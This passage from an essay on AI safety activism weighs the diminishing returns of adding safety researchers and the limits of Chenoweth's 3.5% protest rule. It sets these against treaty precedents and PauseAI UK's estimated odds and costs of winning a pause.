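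Private preparations are evidence in the other direction. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that people at the companies were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Plans made quietly are unlikely to be meant to impress the public. But these plans suggest a fear of social breakdown rather than extinction, since rural property would offer little protection against extinction.

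Some people doubted Coxon's claim about researchers because anyone who really believed in the danger, they thought, would be bombing data centres instead of posting online. Goedecke replies in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that nobody could destroy every data centre, and that people in this field have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, long before any AI company had a share price to promote. Many of them also think that a superintelligence with human values is humanity's best protection, and that whoever builds one first could stop everyone else. Someone who believes this will work hard at an AI company because of the danger. People can also be certain of a danger and still refuse to kill anyone over it.

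### Does each extra person matter more?

Effective altruists often recommend AI safety because it is neglected, meaning that few people work on it compared with the size of the problem. They reason that the first people to enter a field do the most valuable work and later arrivals choose from what is left, a pattern economists call diminishing returns.

One common way to model this is to assume that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, *n*:

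benefit = *k* × ln(*n*)

One more worker then adds about *k* ÷ *n*, where *k* is how useful the work is and *n* is the number of workers. The thousandth worker therefore adds ten times as much as the ten-thousandth. Each doubling adds the same amount, so growing from 1,000 workers to 2,000 achieves as much as growing from 10,000 to 20,000.

The uncertainty in the count matters much less than the disagreement over whether safety research is useful. The next worker adds about twice as much if the field has 1,400 people as if it has 3,000. People who think safety research is vital and people who think it is useless differ by far more than that on how much the worker adds.

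Money is becoming less scarce than people. Funders' plans suggested that philanthropic spending would more than triple in 2026. If it does, the same formula makes an additional dollar worth less than a third of what it was worth a year earlier. The number of workers grows by only about a fifth each year, so the value of an additional worker falls by about 17% a year.

We can't use the formula to compare different kinds of work unless we know *k* for each. About 50 paid staff work at groups that want a halt, so if both kinds of work were equally useful, one more person there would add 40 times as much as one more person in the whole field of 2,000. But a researcher who thinks a pause is impossible would set *k* close to zero for campaigning, a campaigner might do the same for research, and the head counts can't settle their disagreement.

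Some work may do harm, as critics say of the safety research that helped OpenAI make ChatGPT. In that case *k* is negative, and a small field also makes each person's harm larger. People who join because the field is small should first ask whether its work helps.

The formula also treats workers as interchangeable, although senior researchers are much scarcer than beginners. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, and a field has 400 seniors and 1,600 juniors, so every place is full. Another senior would make room for four more juniors, but another junior would add little or nothing because nobody could supervise them. A new graduate could therefore be of little use to AI safety for several years, even if they are right that the field is neglected.

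Protest may not have diminishing returns. Newspapers can ignore a march of 300 people, and one more marcher won't change that, but a prime minister can't easily ignore a crowd of a million. If a campaign has to reach a certain size before it has any effect, people who join while it is small achieve little unless others follow them.

### The 3.5% rule

The best-known threshold of this kind is 3.5% of the population, identified by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that the nonviolent ones were twice as likely to succeed. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no campaign in the data had failed once that share of the population took part in a peak event, such as a mass demonstration.

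The United Kingdom has about 69 million people, so the threshold there would be:

69 million × 0.035 ≈ 2.4 million

That is 2,400 times the highest estimate for PauseAI's march in November 2026. If the crowds doubled every seven months, they would take about six and a half years to reach that size. Even the American "No Kings" protests against President Trump in June 2025 drew between 2 million and 4.8 million people (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025), or at most about 1.4% of the population.

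A campaign for an AI pause could succeed with less than 3.5% of the population taking part. The 3.5% rule describes what happened to campaigns that passed that threshold. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) notes that most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached it. The paper also gives an exception to the rule, Bahrain's 2011–2014 uprising, which failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak.

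The campaigns in the data also had different goals. As Commons Library explains, they wanted to overthrow a government, end an occupation or make a territory independent, and the researchers counted a campaign as a success only if it fully achieved its aim within a year of its peak. Chenoweth warns that the finding may not apply to movements for reform. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and (mis)use of research*, criticises Extinction Rebellion for applying the finding to a liberal democracy.

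The 3.5% rule has two further problems, even when applied to revolutions. First, Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) notes that the data depend on accounts of very different movements, written in different languages and media. Second, almost all the movements took place before anyone had heard of the rule. Organisers used to reach 3.5% because they had built strong organisations, and Chenoweth says nobody knows whether the rule will hold as well when people aim for the number directly.

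Around a million people marched through London in February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the following month. That march is a more relevant precedent for judging PauseAI's hope that a million marchers would force a prime minister to negotiate.

### Small groups that won

Experts have changed international law with far fewer people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Three British scientists reported a hole in the layer in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases, though no mass movement had forced them to.

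Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Hundreds more joined, but professional staff did most of the negotiating. The governments of 122 countries signed a ban in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

These victories were easier than a pause would be. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases, and the governments that signed the landmine treaty could defend themselves in other ways. A pause would deprive some of the world's richest companies of their main source of growth, and a treaty without the United States and China would be close to useless.

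California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53, which shows the same difference on a smaller scale. Small groups of experts can evidently win rules that companies can tolerate, but nobody has yet shown that they can win a rule that stops the companies' main work.

### Do legislators need voters behind them?

PauseAI accepts that governments have agreed to some moratoriums without much public pressure, such as the one on human cloning, but argues that AI is different because so much money is at stake. A legislator may leave a briefing convinced of the danger and still do nothing, because acting means fighting a powerful industry when no voter has asked for it. Acting also puts the legislator's reputation at risk, because a politician looks more foolish for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with everyone else. Organised constituents would make it safer to act.

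Broad public support doesn't make up for the small number of people doing this work. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, but legislators can't tell from a poll whether anyone will vote based on the issue or remember what they did. The local groups fighting data centres have much narrower support, yet they blocked or delayed 75 projects in three months because their members turned up at hearings and knew which officials to blame.

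PauseAI UK hopes to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers who would lobby the way the American sugar industry does. It quotes a politician who got calls for five weeks from people who made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers. But those callers thought they would lose their jobs. Mancur Olson's theory predicts that people with that much at stake will organise and that the general public won't. The AI companies' own employees and suppliers are better placed to copy the sugar lobby than PauseAI's volunteers are.

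A reader of PauseAI UK's plans tried to estimate its chance of getting a government to act through a mass march. The reader gave a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10% chance of a disaster large enough to bring out the crowds, and a 10% chance that the government would respond:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

That is 0.5%. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers an estimate of 30% for the chance of a disaster, which would raise the result to 1.5%. Multiplying the numbers treats them as independent, which probably makes the result too low, because a government would be more willing to act after a disaster. But the reader also wanted to lower it to account for protests that would have happened without PauseAI and for Britain's limited power to bring about a treaty.

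A 0.5% chance of getting a pause is small, but PauseAI UK costs only about £100,000 a year. If a pause lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, and a 0.5% chance of one would be worth 400,000 lives. For those who think a pause would put a more dangerous government in the lead, the same 0.5% is a chance of doing harm.
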